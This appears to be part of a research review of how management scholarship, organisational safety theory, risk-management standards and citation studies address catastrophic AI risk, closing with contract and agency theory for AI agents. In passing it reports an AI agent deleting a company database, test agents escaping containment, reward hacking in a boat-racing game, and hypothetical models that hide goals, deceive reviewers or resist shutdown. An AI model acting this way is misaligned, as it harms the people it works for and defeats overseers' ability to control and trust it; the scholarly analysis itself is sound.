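Calls for papers are a good guide to what a field's editors want to publish. Academy of Management Review's *AMR Special Topic Forum* (2024) listed nine groups of questions about AI, on subjects such as decision-making, creativity, teamwork, company reputations and strategy. Those closest to catastrophe were about security, privacy, equality and AI's effects on water use and carbon emissions.

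Scholars of information systems, the business-school field that studies how organisations use computing, had similar interests. MIS Quarterly's *Managing AI*, a call for papers due in November 2019, invited research on management practices that "enhance value or mitigate harm". The editors urged managers to learn to govern AI "before it spirals out of their control", but they worried that managers would fall behind a fast-moving technology, not that machines would resist them.

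The guest editors of *Management and Organization Review* took a different starting point in *Opportunities and Challenges of Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Management and Organizational Innovation*, their 2024 invitation to authors. They wrote that earlier studies of information technology in organisations had "mostly taken a 'tool' perspective" and assumed that only people have agency. They suggested that AI can act without waiting for human control, which is close to the agent framing. But the problems they raised were inside the firm, such as how to manage "AI employees". Their one example of the "dark sides" of adopting AI was that competitors would become too alike for any of them to gain an advantage.

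Management journals do cite computer scientists' warnings about AI, but they can leave out what the warnings are about. *Capturing a Moving Target*, an editorial by Stollberger, Anand and Dick in the journal *Human Relations*, cites the 2024 version of Bengio and colleagues' paper on extreme AI risks as an example of scholars who are "more skeptical" about AI in organisations. It lists the paper beside an article on whether software that analyses staff data dehumanises employees, then turns to whether AI will automate jobs or help people do them. A reader would not learn from this that Bengio and colleagues were worried about losing control of AI altogether.

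An exception is Zwass (2024), who warned readers of the *Journal of Management Information Systems* in *Editorial Introduction* that autonomous AI could pose "existential threats to humanity". Zwass pointed them to a new statement on extreme risks by 25 leading figures in AI, probably the same paper by Bengio and colleagues, and asked them to consider where their field could help. The papers in that issue covered other subjects, including fake news, cloud security and online shopping. Walther (2026), in *Tech Companies Can't Stop an AI Apocalypse Alone*, gave a similar warning on the Wharton business school's website, but as commentary rather than research.

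A search found no count of management papers on catastrophic AI risk, so it is unclear how rare they are. The editorials and calls for papers show what a handful of journals asked for, which may differ from what they published.

### Why the subject is missing

None of these editors explains the omission. One plausible reason is that most firms buy AI from a few developers, so a manager who chooses a chatbot can affect jobs, costs and customers' privacy but has almost no influence over whether the underlying model is aligned. Researchers who study that manager's decisions have little reason to ask about extinction.

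Like economists, management scholars are also hindered by slow journals and a lack of data. Stollberger and colleagues cite an average of 49 weeks for a paper that goes through three rounds of revision. Researchers who study workplaces also have no AI catastrophe to observe.

The field's theories of AI are also at an early stage. In *The Acceleration of Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers, Hunt and colleagues (2026) write that management scholars are "only beginning to theorise" AI's effects and often treat all AI as one thing. Scholars who do not distinguish a program that predicts sales from an agent that acts on its own will find it hard to ask whether the agent could escape control.

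Management research says little about AI catastrophe even though the field is interested in disasters. Organization and Management Theory's *Managing extreme events* (2025) advertised a special issue on how to foresee, prepare for and recover from extreme events. The field also has critics of AI, but the editorial most strongly against "unbridled enthusiasm", *On The Juggernaut of Artificial Intelligence in Organizations, Research and Society*, is about AI taking over more and more of social life, not catastrophe.

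### Normal accidents

In 1984 the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will produce disasters however careful their operators are. The parts of these technologies interact in ways that nobody can fully foresee, and they are tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads to the next too quickly for people to step in. A surprise can therefore become an accident before anyone understands it. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they result from the system's design, not because they are frequent.

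Perrow's best-known case was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room suggested it had closed. Other readings contradicted one another, and the operators, who thought the reactor held too much water, cut the emergency water supply. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that the operators had trained only for the faults they expected, which did not include this combination.

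The deletion of PocketOS's database fits this pattern on a small scale. The access token, the deletion command and the storage of backups alongside the data all worked as designed. But an agent with a small task unexpectedly combined them, and nine seconds was too short for anyone to intervene. Railway loosened the coupling when it extended its delay on deletions.

If frontier AI is both complex and tightly coupled, adding safeguards may not be enough, because every safeguard is another part that can interact with the rest. Perrow thought society should abandon the worst such technologies, including nuclear power. The theory is hard to test, though, because researchers have no agreed way to measure either property.

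### High-reliability organisations

Other researchers asked why some organisations run dangerous technologies for years with very few accidents. Beginning in the 1980s, a group at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants, which it called high-reliability organisations. As Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Unsafe at any AUC*, these organisations all treat small irregularities as warnings, value maintenance as well as innovation, have people check one another's work, and investigate failures to improve the system rather than to find someone to blame.

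The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which controls the quality of work on submarine hulls, is a likely example, though Kroll and colleagues do not use the label for it. The Navy set it up in 1963 after a submarine sank with everyone aboard, and has lost only one submarine at sea since, the USS *Scorpion* in 1968. The Navy had shortened the *Scorpion*'s overhaul and left out safety-critical work to return it to service faster. Experts still dispute why it sank, so the case is better evidence of SUBSAFE's later success than of the harm caused by skipping that work.

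An AI developer would find this record hard to copy. Carrier crews land aircraft thousands of times and learn from each mistake, but nobody can practise on a system that is able to take control. A company also can't simply create a safety culture. In experiments cited by Kroll and colleagues, appointing a devil's advocate had little effect when the rest of the team knew the dissent was only a role. In 1993 the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against near-accidents with US nuclear weapons and found more support for Perrow's pessimistic one.

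### How warnings become normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the *Challenger* disaster to study how an organisation with elaborate safety rules can gradually stop recognising a danger. The space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing seven astronauts. Rubber seals called O-rings, meant to keep hot gas inside the booster rockets, had failed in the cold.

Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights. Each time a shuttle came back safely, the damage seemed more acceptable, until people at NASA regarded it as routine. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, in which a departure from the safety standard becomes the new standard because nothing has gone wrong yet. The safe flights were weak evidence of safety. The *Challenger* disaster happened on the 25th shuttle mission, and even if each flight had a 1 in 20 chance of disaster,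 there would be a 29% chance of 24 safe flights in a row.

The night before the launch, engineers at the contractor, Morton Thiokol, argued against it because of the cold forecast. By then the burden of proof had reversed, and the engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe, which they could not do. Vaughan explains the decision without assuming bad intent, since the managers who approved the launch sincerely believed it would go well.

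### From the shuttle to AI developers

Barkett and colleagues apply Vaughan's theory to AI developers. They identify four mechanisms in earlier disasters and find a parallel for each.

| Mechanism | Example from a past disaster | Parallel in AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to produce makes safety work look like a delay | NASA's launch schedule had already slipped several times | Developers compete with one another, and the US competes with China |
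| People take past success as proof of safety | Shuttles returned safely with damaged O-rings | A release without incident makes it harder to demand stricter standards for the next model |
| Information does not reach those who could act on it | Staff at Three Mile Island handled small faults informally, without systematic reports | Safety researchers' concerns may not affect release decisions |
| Oversight loses its independence | Boeing employees did much of the regulator's certification work on the 737 MAX | Developers write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies |

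The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show how small steps can add up to a disaster. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, because software called MCAS kept pushing the nose down in response to faulty sensor data. Boeing had designed MCAS as a minor system for rare situations, but later gave it more power over the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. Managers at the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, overruled their own engineers' concerns about the certification.

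As an AI example, Barkett and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing escaped containment and broke into another organisation's live systems. The incident shows that containment failed, but not that OpenAI had come to accept such failures. Showing that would require evidence that the company had treated earlier warnings as ordinary faults rather than as reasons to stop.

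They also argue that AI developers are in a worse position than NASA or Boeing because all four mechanisms operate at once, whereas in the past the mechanisms "appeared singly". This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the three disasters shared all four.

### What three disasters can show

Comparing disasters is a good way to find out how organisations fail, because official inquiries uncover memos, meetings and decisions that companies normally keep private. But it cannot show how often the same conditions lead to failure. Suppose 100 companies work under heavy pressure to produce and three of them have a disaster. A study of those three would find pressure in every case but miss the 97 companies that had the same pressure and no disaster. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found similar dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power,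 aviation, healthcare and rail. The review makes it less likely that their three cases are unusual, but it does not provide a failure rate either.

The evidence about AI companies is also ambiguous. Safety researchers have resigned and companies have revised their safety policies, but both could happen in an organisation that is learning or one that is drifting. Barkett and colleagues concede that "consistency is not proof" and propose testing whether companies' policies change when new safety evidence appears, which would suggest learning, or loosen when a rival gets ahead, which would suggest drift. Anthropic's decision in August 2026 to raise its rating of misalignment risk would count as learning, though a single revision is too little to establish a pattern.

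The theory also does not imply that an AI disaster would threaten humanity. Kroll and colleagues, who work in the related tradition of system-safety engineering, draw on many of the same disasters but reject the idea of existential risk from AI because they think it distracts from how harm arises in real systems. They cite a healthcare program that used past spending to judge how ill patients were. Black patients in the US have less spent on them for the same conditions, so the program underestimated their needs, although its developers had been trying to avoid bias.

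### Risk management and its gaps

Many organisations also use a more formal method, set out in ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management. They set criteria for acceptable risk, identify what could go wrong, analyse how likely and how serious it would be, compare the result with the criteria, and treat any risk that is too high, repeating the process until the remaining risk is acceptable. In the British nuclear industry, for example, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

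ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. A company could follow it and still treat a late product as a bigger risk than a disaster that harms outsiders. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) consider the standard less suitable for advanced AI because much of the harm would fall on society rather than the developer. They prefer product-safety standards, which define risk as the probability and severity of harm.

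*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviewed how well each step works for frontier AI and found problems throughout, starting with the criteria. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, such as a promise to add safeguards once a model can help someone make a biological weapon. These thresholds describe what a model can do, but not how likely anyone is to use it to make such a weapon or how many people would die, so they can't be compared with the nuclear industry's figure of one in 10,000.

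Many developers also measure marginal risk, the extra risk a new model adds to a baseline such as the company's previous model or a competitor's. If each release is 10% riskier than the last, every increase looks small, but after ten releases the risk is 2.6 times what it was. This is a numerical example of the normalisation of deviance, and it can happen even if every company reports its figures honestly.

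The analysis step lacks data. Nobody has records of AI systems escaping human control on a large scale, and databases of smaller incidents depend on voluntary reports, which favour incidents that attracted publicity. Evidence on safeguards is also limited. Developers can train a model to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but attackers can often recover it. In one public competition, participants made more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies.

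At the evaluation step, developers have no settled way to combine different risks, such as cyberattacks and discrimination, into one judgment. It is also unclear whether a single unacceptable risk should block a model. Some developers now write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers designed these for well-understood technologies, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety.

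### When nobody knows how to make the system safe

Someone who doubts that researchers know how to align advanced AI could object that good organisation will not help. Engineers could inspect an O-ring and measure the damage, but AI developers cannot inspect a model's goals this way because, as Touzet and colleagues point out, they lack "a complete, first-principles blueprint" of how the model works. A company could therefore report every anomaly and protect every dissenter, yet still release a model with hidden goals.

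Barkett and colleagues do not claim that better management would align a model, but their recommendations suggest a reply. Like Bengio and colleagues, they would make developers show that a system is safe before going further. They would also give the power to halt a release to people who do not report to those who want it. Under these rules, not knowing how to make a system safe would be a reason to stop. The engineers at Morton Thiokol could see that the launch should wait for warmer weather without knowing how to build a better seal.

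The reply has limits, because a deceptive model could produce evidence that satisfies an honest and independent reviewer. Also, if convincing evidence is impossible to obtain, the rule amounts to an indefinite halt. A company that halts alone may lose to its rivals, as in the economists' models of racing firms.

Better organisation would therefore help with some problems more than others. Ziosi and colleagues class the inconsistent use of thresholds and the shortage of independent assessors as failures to implement accepted practice, which companies and regulators could start to correct now. They class how to make unlearning last as a question on which scientists do not yet agree. A well-run company would find out sooner that its safeguards do not last, but it would still need researchers to invent better ones.

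## Who writes with whom, and who cites whom?

Citation counts can cover thousands of papers, but they are crude. They would record the *Human Relations* editorial's passing mention of Bengio and colleagues as a link between management research and AI safety. Two recent studies comparing AI safety with AI ethics find that the two communities rarely write together or discuss each other's views, though some of the published figures exaggerate the gap. A third study maps research on global catastrophes. On that map, papers on AI are close to philosophy, while economists' papers are scattered. None of the three studies measures how often computer scientists, philosophers, economists, lawyers and management scholars cite one another.

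### What the counts can show

A co-authorship network links two researchers if they have written a paper together. It is good evidence of collaboration, but it misses people who read another field's work and then write alone. Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI and Jones's papers on growth and extinction, however many disciplines they draw on, would add no links because each has a single author.

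Citations can link people who have never met. They also have a direction, so counting them can show, for example, whether lawyers cite computer scientists who never cite them back. But a simple count gives every citation equal weight, whether the author builds on the work, attacks it or only mentions it in a list.

Bibliographic coupling treats two papers as close if their reference lists overlap. Two papers that both cite Bostrom and Ord are close by this measure even if neither author has heard of the other. The method works for new papers that nobody has cited yet. But opponents often cite the same works, so closeness does not mean agreement.

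Homophily is the share of links in a network that join members of the same group. A homophily figure means little unless it is compared with the value expected from random mixing. If 90 of 100 researchers work on safety, 10 work on ethics, and they all choose co-authors at random, about 81% of the links will join two safety researchers (0.9 × 0.9) and 1% will join two ethics researchers (0.1 × 0.1). Homophily is then about 82%, although nobody prefers their own group. If the groups were the same size, random choice would give about 50%, and 82% would be a sign of strong separation.

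### Safety and ethics at AI conferences

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard papers that were not mainly about either subject. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

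They needed the language model because the keywords were unreliable. In a test on 225 papers, the safety keywords flagged 41% of the papers they should have excluded, and the ethics keywords flagged 56%. The model was much more reliable, agreeing with one human reader on 109 of 120 decisions and with another on 113.

The keywords also determined each paper's label. A paper that matched only safety keywords counted as "pure" safety, one that matched only ethics keywords as "pure" ethics, and the rest as mixed. There were 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed papers (9.5%). The safety list includes "existential risk" and "power-seeking", but also "interpretability", "testing" and "jailbreaking", so many of the safety papers may have nothing to do with catastrophe. A single mention of "misinformation" or "copyright" could make a safety paper mixed.

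For the co-authorship network, Roytburg and Miller kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. They report a homophily of 83.1%, with 73.5% of the links involving a safety researcher staying within safety and 68.2% of those involving an ethics researcher staying within ethics. They do not give the value expected from random mixing, but one can calculate it from these figures. For every 100 links between the two groups, there must be about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. Safety researchers therefore account for about 55% of the ends of links, and random mixing would give a homophily of about 51%, far below the reported 83.1%.

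It is less clear whose collaborations the 83.1% describes. Just over half of the authors in the network (2,328) are mixed, meaning their papers match keywords from both lists. The three percentages agree if the calculation either leaves these people out or assigns each of them to one side. The remaining authors cannot all be pure by the paper's own definition. A pure author's papers match keywords from only one list, so a pure safety author and a pure ethics author could never have written a paper together, and homophily would be 100% by definition. Roytburg and Miller must have used a looser rule, which they do not explain. The 83.1% also does not show how people who work on both subjects collaborate, though they matter most for judging how separate the communities are.

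Roytburg and Miller also built a network of papers, linking papers that share an author. Homophily is lower there, at 71.2%, which they attribute to a small number of "bridge" authors who write both safety and ethics papers and so link the two.

To test whether their results could be due to chance, the researchers compared the real network with random versions of it, called null models. One type kept all the links but shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors. The other kept each author's number of links but rewired the links at random. Homophily was higher in the real network than in nearly all of the random ones.

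The table compares the main results with chance. The chance values for homophily follow from the published percentages, as above, and the others come from shuffling the labels.

| Measure | Observed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Homophily among authors | 83.1% | about 51% |
| Homophily among papers | 71.2% | about 52% |
| Safety–ethics paths that run through the best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
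| Safety–ethics paths that run through the best-connected 1% | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Safety–ethics pairs within five steps of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% |

A path here is the shortest chain of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. According to the abstract, 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the connections between the communities, but in the results the figure is for the best-connected 5% of authors. These authors carry 88.1% of the paths, and would carry 86.4% if the safety and ethics labels were assigned at random. Prolific authors therefore carry most of the paths however the network is divided into two groups.

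The claim that the connection is unusually fragile has the same problem. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of paths running through the top 1% fell to zero, but it also fell to zero in both kinds of random network.

The last row of the table is better, though modest, evidence of separation. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other, compared with 23.6% of pairs within safety. But only 15.0% of pairs within ethics can, so ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers. At seven steps, the difference between same-community and cross-community pairs is no longer statistically significant.

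Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship because it shows active collaboration, whereas citations are a noisy sign of whether anyone has taken up an idea. They acknowledge that their results therefore show social and institutional separation, and that the safety and ethics communities may still influence each other. Co-authorship data would not show, for example, that a safety researcher reads ethics papers every week.

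### Confronting, ignoring or building on the other side

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined what AI ethics and AI safety papers say about each other's community. They collected 3,555 papers, split almost equally between the two fields. The ethics papers are the complete proceedings of that field's two main conferences since 2018. AI safety has no comparable conference, so they added work by 35 laboratories and individual researchers to an earlier collection of safety papers, including preprints (papers posted online before peer review).

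GPT-6 Luna, a language model, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement and on integration. Engagement measures how directly a paper discusses the other community's positions, and integration measures how far it combines the concerns of both. Scores of 1 or 2 count as low and 3 or 4 as high, so the two scores together give four modes. The percentages are shares of each community's papers.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
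|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 24 (1.4%) | 48 (2.7%) |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 21 (1.2%) | 38 (2.1%) |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 26 (1.5%) | 6 (0.3%) |

95.4% of the papers don't engage with the other community. Of the rest, 72 coexist with it, 59 build bridges to it and 32 confront it. Ethics researchers are more than four times as likely as safety researchers to reject the other side's framing outright. Some argue, for example, that people who worry about losing control of AI assume it has abilities that real systems often lack.

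"Disengagement" is a strong word for what the scores measure. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the communities. But a paper also counts as disengaged if the other community has no bearing on its subject. Most papers in any field ignore most other fields, and a paper that tests how a robot explores a maze has little reason to discuss hiring discrimination. Even papers that cite the other community in passing can count as disengaged. About 25% of the ethics papers and 40% of the safety papers refer to the other community at least once, and most of these are still in the category.

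We would need a comparison, such as how often computer vision papers discuss the views of robotics researchers, to tell whether researchers ignore the other community because they refuse to engage with it or because its work is irrelevant to theirs. It would also help to look only at papers on problems that both communities study, since ignoring the other community is stronger evidence of refusal when it has worked on the same problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found several such problems, including how to explain a model's decisions, design trustworthy benchmarks and govern AI.

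The study may also have missed some bridges because it excludes papers on "sociotechnical AI safety", an approach that brings social science into safety research and that its authors call a natural candidate for bridging.

The language model's scores are also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves, and their scores initially agreed only moderately with the model's, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Where the scores differed, they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores if they found the reasons justified. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but these higher figures are not an independent check, because the model's reasons had influenced the revised scores.

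They checked every paper that the model first placed in one of the three small categories, but only 100 of those it labeled disengaged. If 2% of the disengaged labels were wrong, the model would have missed about 67 papers, more than the 59 that build bridges, and a sample of 100 would have had a 13% chance of including none of them. Errors of this size would not change the finding that most papers do not discuss the other community, but they might change the comparison between the 59 bridge-building papers and the 32 confrontational ones.

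The few papers that do engage show where the communities meet. Moral reasoning, including whose values a model should follow, features as a remedy in about 31% of both the bridging and the confronting papers, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. None of these 91 papers works on making models robust against attacks, a subject that a fifth of the disengaged papers address. Catastrophic risk, and the question of how to frame it, comes up in 44% of the bridging papers and 44% of the confronting ones, but in only 21% of those that merely coexist. So when safety and ethics researchers discuss each other's positions, catastrophe is often part of the discussion, whether or not they find common ground. (A second language model identified these themes, and nobody checked its work against an independent reading.)

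This study compares communities that each draw on several disciplines. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say it is an open question whether some of the tension comes more from the different mix of disciplines on each side than from disagreement about values.

### Where AI sits in research on global catastrophes

Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) cover more disciplines in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of academic work, for "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" and found 3,437 documents. Many used "existential risk" in another sense, such as a danger to one patient or one industry, and about half shared too few references with the rest to be placed on the final map, which contains 1,105 documents.

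They grouped the documents by bibliographic coupling, which links documents that cite the same references. A reference that many documents share counts for less than a rare one, since two papers that both cite a famous book may have little else in common. If 50 documents cite a book, it adds one-fiftieth of a point to the link between any two of them, while a reference that only two documents cite adds half a point. This produced ten clusters, on subjects such as AI, climate change, pandemics, governance and food security.

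The AI cluster overlaps most with the "Foundations" cluster, which contains Bostrom's definition of existential risk and arguments about what we owe to future generations. Much of that work is philosophy. Jehn and colleagues think the overlap is large because many early scholars of existential risk were particularly interested in AI. AI is also the largest topic, and clusters with more papers tend to overlap more with others. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because climate change is nearly as large and overlaps less with AI than "Foundations" does.

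Philosophers also appear in the AI cluster, which includes Müller and Cannon's criticism of the standard argument, Critch and Krueger's research agenda for computer scientists, and legal scholarship on whether AI systems should count as persons. These authors share enough references for the method to group them, although they want different things from the law and disagree about the danger.

Economics has no cluster of its own. Acemoglu and Lensman's model of how fast to adopt a dangerous technology is in the risk management cluster, with papers on corporate planning and on supply chains during the Covid-19 pandemic. A survey of how economists think about catastrophes, including AI, is in the food security cluster. But the AI cluster contains a model of teams that give up safety for speed in a race to build AI, much like the one by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. So economic framing has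 reached the AI literature, although economists' own papers mostly share references with papers on other subjects.

The method can misplace important work. Carlsmith's report and Kasirzadeh's paper on accumulative risk did not connect to the main group, and Jehn and colleagues found them only by going through the unconnected documents by hand. They explain that such documents may share few references with the others, or that OpenAlex may list their references incompletely. The search terms also exclude work that describes the same danger in other words, such as a lawyer's paper on "systemic risk" or an economist's paper on "transformative AI".

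### Forums, preprints and funders

Much AI safety research is missing from catalogues like OpenAlex. Researchers often publish it as preprints or as posts on LessWrong, a forum popular with the rationalist community, and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. These posts do not show up in scholarly search engines. Jehn and colleagues cite an earlier count in which only a small fraction of AI alignment research had appeared through traditional academic channels.

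AI safety researchers who don't publish in the usual academic venues usually avoid them because they are slow. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is "like three years in the rest of the world". David Krueger, a professor of AI in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write machine-learning papers, or were too busy.

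In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues study how this community formed and describe four activities that keep it together: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and competitions with cash prizes. A student might discover the subject on a forum, get career advice there and later read new research on the same site. They argue that these activities spread shared moral convictions along with technical knowledge, and that members carry both into companies, universities and government.

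Money helped the community grow. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, gave grants to many of its organisations and projects before FTX went bankrupt and the fund dissolved. Some grants paid for computer science professors to take a term off teaching. Ahmed said in an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that such professors saw the money as an ordinary grant and did not ask what ideas lay behind it.

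Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder that Transformer discusses, and has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of very powerful AI. It is also Transformer's main funder. Many safety organisations depend on a few donors, most of them connected with effective altruism, because government research agencies have shown little interest in alignment. Staff at these organisations tend to live and work in London or around San Francisco.

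This suggests a more ordinary explanation for some of the separation in co-authorship networks. People write papers with colleagues in their own building who are paid from the same grant. An ethics researcher in another city may be missing from those papers even if no one has rejected her ideas.

Insularity still causes problems. Researchers who study language processing complain in Transformer that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour, keep reinventing existing methods. Entry can also be difficult. To join the Alignment Forum, a person must first win the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough.

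Ahmed and her colleagues are not neutral observers. Their paper appeared in a special issue on AI and power, and one of its editors, Jenna Burrell, places herself roughly in the AI ethics community. The editors told Hendrix that several papers in the issue had struggled to find a publisher, partly because reviewers in computing disliked criticism of their field. Growiec similarly complained of economics journals that would not consider extinction. Databases of published papers may therefore under-represent both work on AI safety and criticism of it.

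Roytburg and Miller left out preprints because they haven't been peer reviewed and because many later appear at conferences, so including them could count the same work twice. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh included preprints but warn that their collection may miss debates on forums and social media.

It is hard to know which way these gaps bias the results. Safety researchers write many forum posts for one another, and including these posts would make the community look more closed. But people from different disciplines also argue with one another on forums. Weil answered objections to his liability proposal online, and Growiec used a forum to ask why economists ignore AI takeover. Neither exchange would appear in a network of conference papers.

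### How to measure all five disciplines

A study of citation between the five disciplines would have to choose works by subject. It could start with those that discuss severe harm from advanced AI, whatever they call it, and include books, law review articles, economists' working papers and the more substantial forum posts. The researchers would then count how often each discipline cites itself and each of the others, which would give a table of 25 numbers.

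Each number would need to be compared with what we would expect by chance. Suppose that legal papers make 1,000 citations to work by the other four disciplines, and that computer scientists wrote 70% of that work and economists 10%. Lawyers with no preference would cite computer scientists about 700 times and economists about 100 times, simply because economists wrote less of the work. If the real counts were 850 and 20, lawyers would be relying heavily on computer science and largely ignoring economics. The comparison should also account for each publication's age, because a philosophy book from 2014 has had more time to collect citations than an economics paper from 2025.

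The researchers would also have to read a sample of the citations to see what they were for. Two people could separately record whether each citation uses a result, disputes it or only mentions it, and compare their answers before looking at anyone else's reasons. This would distinguish between an economist who uses a probability from a survey of AI researchers and an editor who only lists a famous paper.

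The hardest decision might be how to assign people to disciplines. Kasirzadeh has posts in a philosophy department and a software department at Carnegie Mellon, and another at Google DeepMind. If the study classified people by department, her citation of a computer science paper could count as a citation between disciplines or within one. Classifying them by publication venue would be simpler, but it would count a philosopher who publishes at a machine-learning conference as a computer scientist. The researchers could count citations both ways and see which results change.

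## Which ideas have crossed from one discipline to another?

Computer scientists have used contract theory to explain why AI systems misread their instructions, and a lawyer and a philosopher have used game theory to argue that AI systems should have some legal rights. Safety engineers have contributed a method for analysing accidents, and mathematicians began working on AI risk in 2026. Such exchanges are rare. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only 59 bridge-building papers among 3,555. Many of the borrowed ideas were designed for people, who want money, fear prison and have reputations to protect. These ideas explain the most when researchers work out what changes if an AI system has none of these motives.

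### Contracts that cannot foresee everything

In reinforcement learning, a common way to train AI, the designer writes a reward function, which scores every action in every situation. OpenAI once rewarded a program for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game, expecting it to race. The program instead learned to score more points by circling a few targets and never finishing the race.

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and law and economics professor Gillian Hadfield compare the reward function to a contract. An ideal contract would state what each party owes in every possible circumstance, but real contracts leave gaps. For example, a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 does not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten. Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons.

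| Why contracts leave gaps | Why reward functions leave gaps |
|---|---|
| The parties cannot think of every circumstance | Designers cannot foresee every side effect |
| Careful drafting is expensive | Careful engineering is expensive |
| Courts cannot verify some of what matters | Nobody knows how to teach a system some of what matters |
| The parties expect to renegotiate | Designers expect to revise the reward |
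| A party may hide information to get better terms | An advanced system may hide information to keep its present reward |

The comparison suggests that carelessness alone doesn't explain the boat's behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", which implies that designers should plan for them.

People manage with incomplete contracts because courts and social norms fill the gaps. Suppose a worker earns a fee for each box she carries across a room. If a vase later appears in her path, she walks around it, although her contract does not mention vases. If she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or get a bad reputation, and she would probably feel ashamed. A robot that earns reward only for moving boxes has none of these reasons to avoid the vase and knocks it over.

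Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think writing all the missing norms into the robot would be as hopeless as writing a complete contract. For example, most people would want the robot to break the vase if the boxes contain urgent medical equipment, but perhaps not if the patients consider the vase sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building systems that can predict what a community would condemn and count its disapproval against an action.

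Economics also offers more specific advice. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that paying teachers a fixed salary can be better than giving them bonuses for test scores, because bonuses draw effort away from skills that are hard to measure, such as creative problem-solving. Similarly, a designer who can measure a self-driving car's speed accurately but its courtesy only roughly may need to reward speed less.

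In 2018, a robot's ignorance of norms looked like a large part of the problem, but language models have since learned a great deal about norms from human writing. They can still break rules they know, as the PocketOS deletion showed. Outside its job, an AI system also has no savings that a court could take and no neighbours who could shun it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that such penalties are hard to carry over to AI. Designers therefore have to use training to supply the restraint that a worker gets partly from other people.

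### Incentives, monitoring and sanctions

A principal–agent problem arises when one person (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who knows more about the work and may have different interests. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) combines the economic theory of this problem with the law of agency, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield did not discuss.

In one of Kolt's examples, a user gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user does not specify which methods are acceptable, when the agent should report back or whether it may hire others. The law has default answers for human agents. They owe a duty of loyalty to the principal, the person they act for, so the principal does not have to list everything they must not do. They can generally appoint a sub-agent only if they reasonably believe the principal consents, or in an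 emergency when they cannot reach the principal.

These defaults work because principals and courts can influence human agents. The usual methods are much weaker with software.

| Method | With a human agent | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Profit-sharing gives the agent a reason to serve the principal | The agent does not necessarily want money |
| Monitoring | Managers review the work and auditors check the accounts | The agent may act too fast, and on too large a scale, for people to follow |
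| Sanctions | The agent fears dismissal, fines, prison or disgrace | Fines and prison may mean nothing to it, and it may resist a shutdown |

A developer could try to restore the old methods by making an AI agent care about its own money or freedom. But an agent that wanted money would have a conflict of interest with its user, which is the problem agency law tries to solve. An agent that valued its freedom would have reason to resist shutdown. Developers could use other AI systems as monitors, but those systems might fail in the same ways as the agents they watch.

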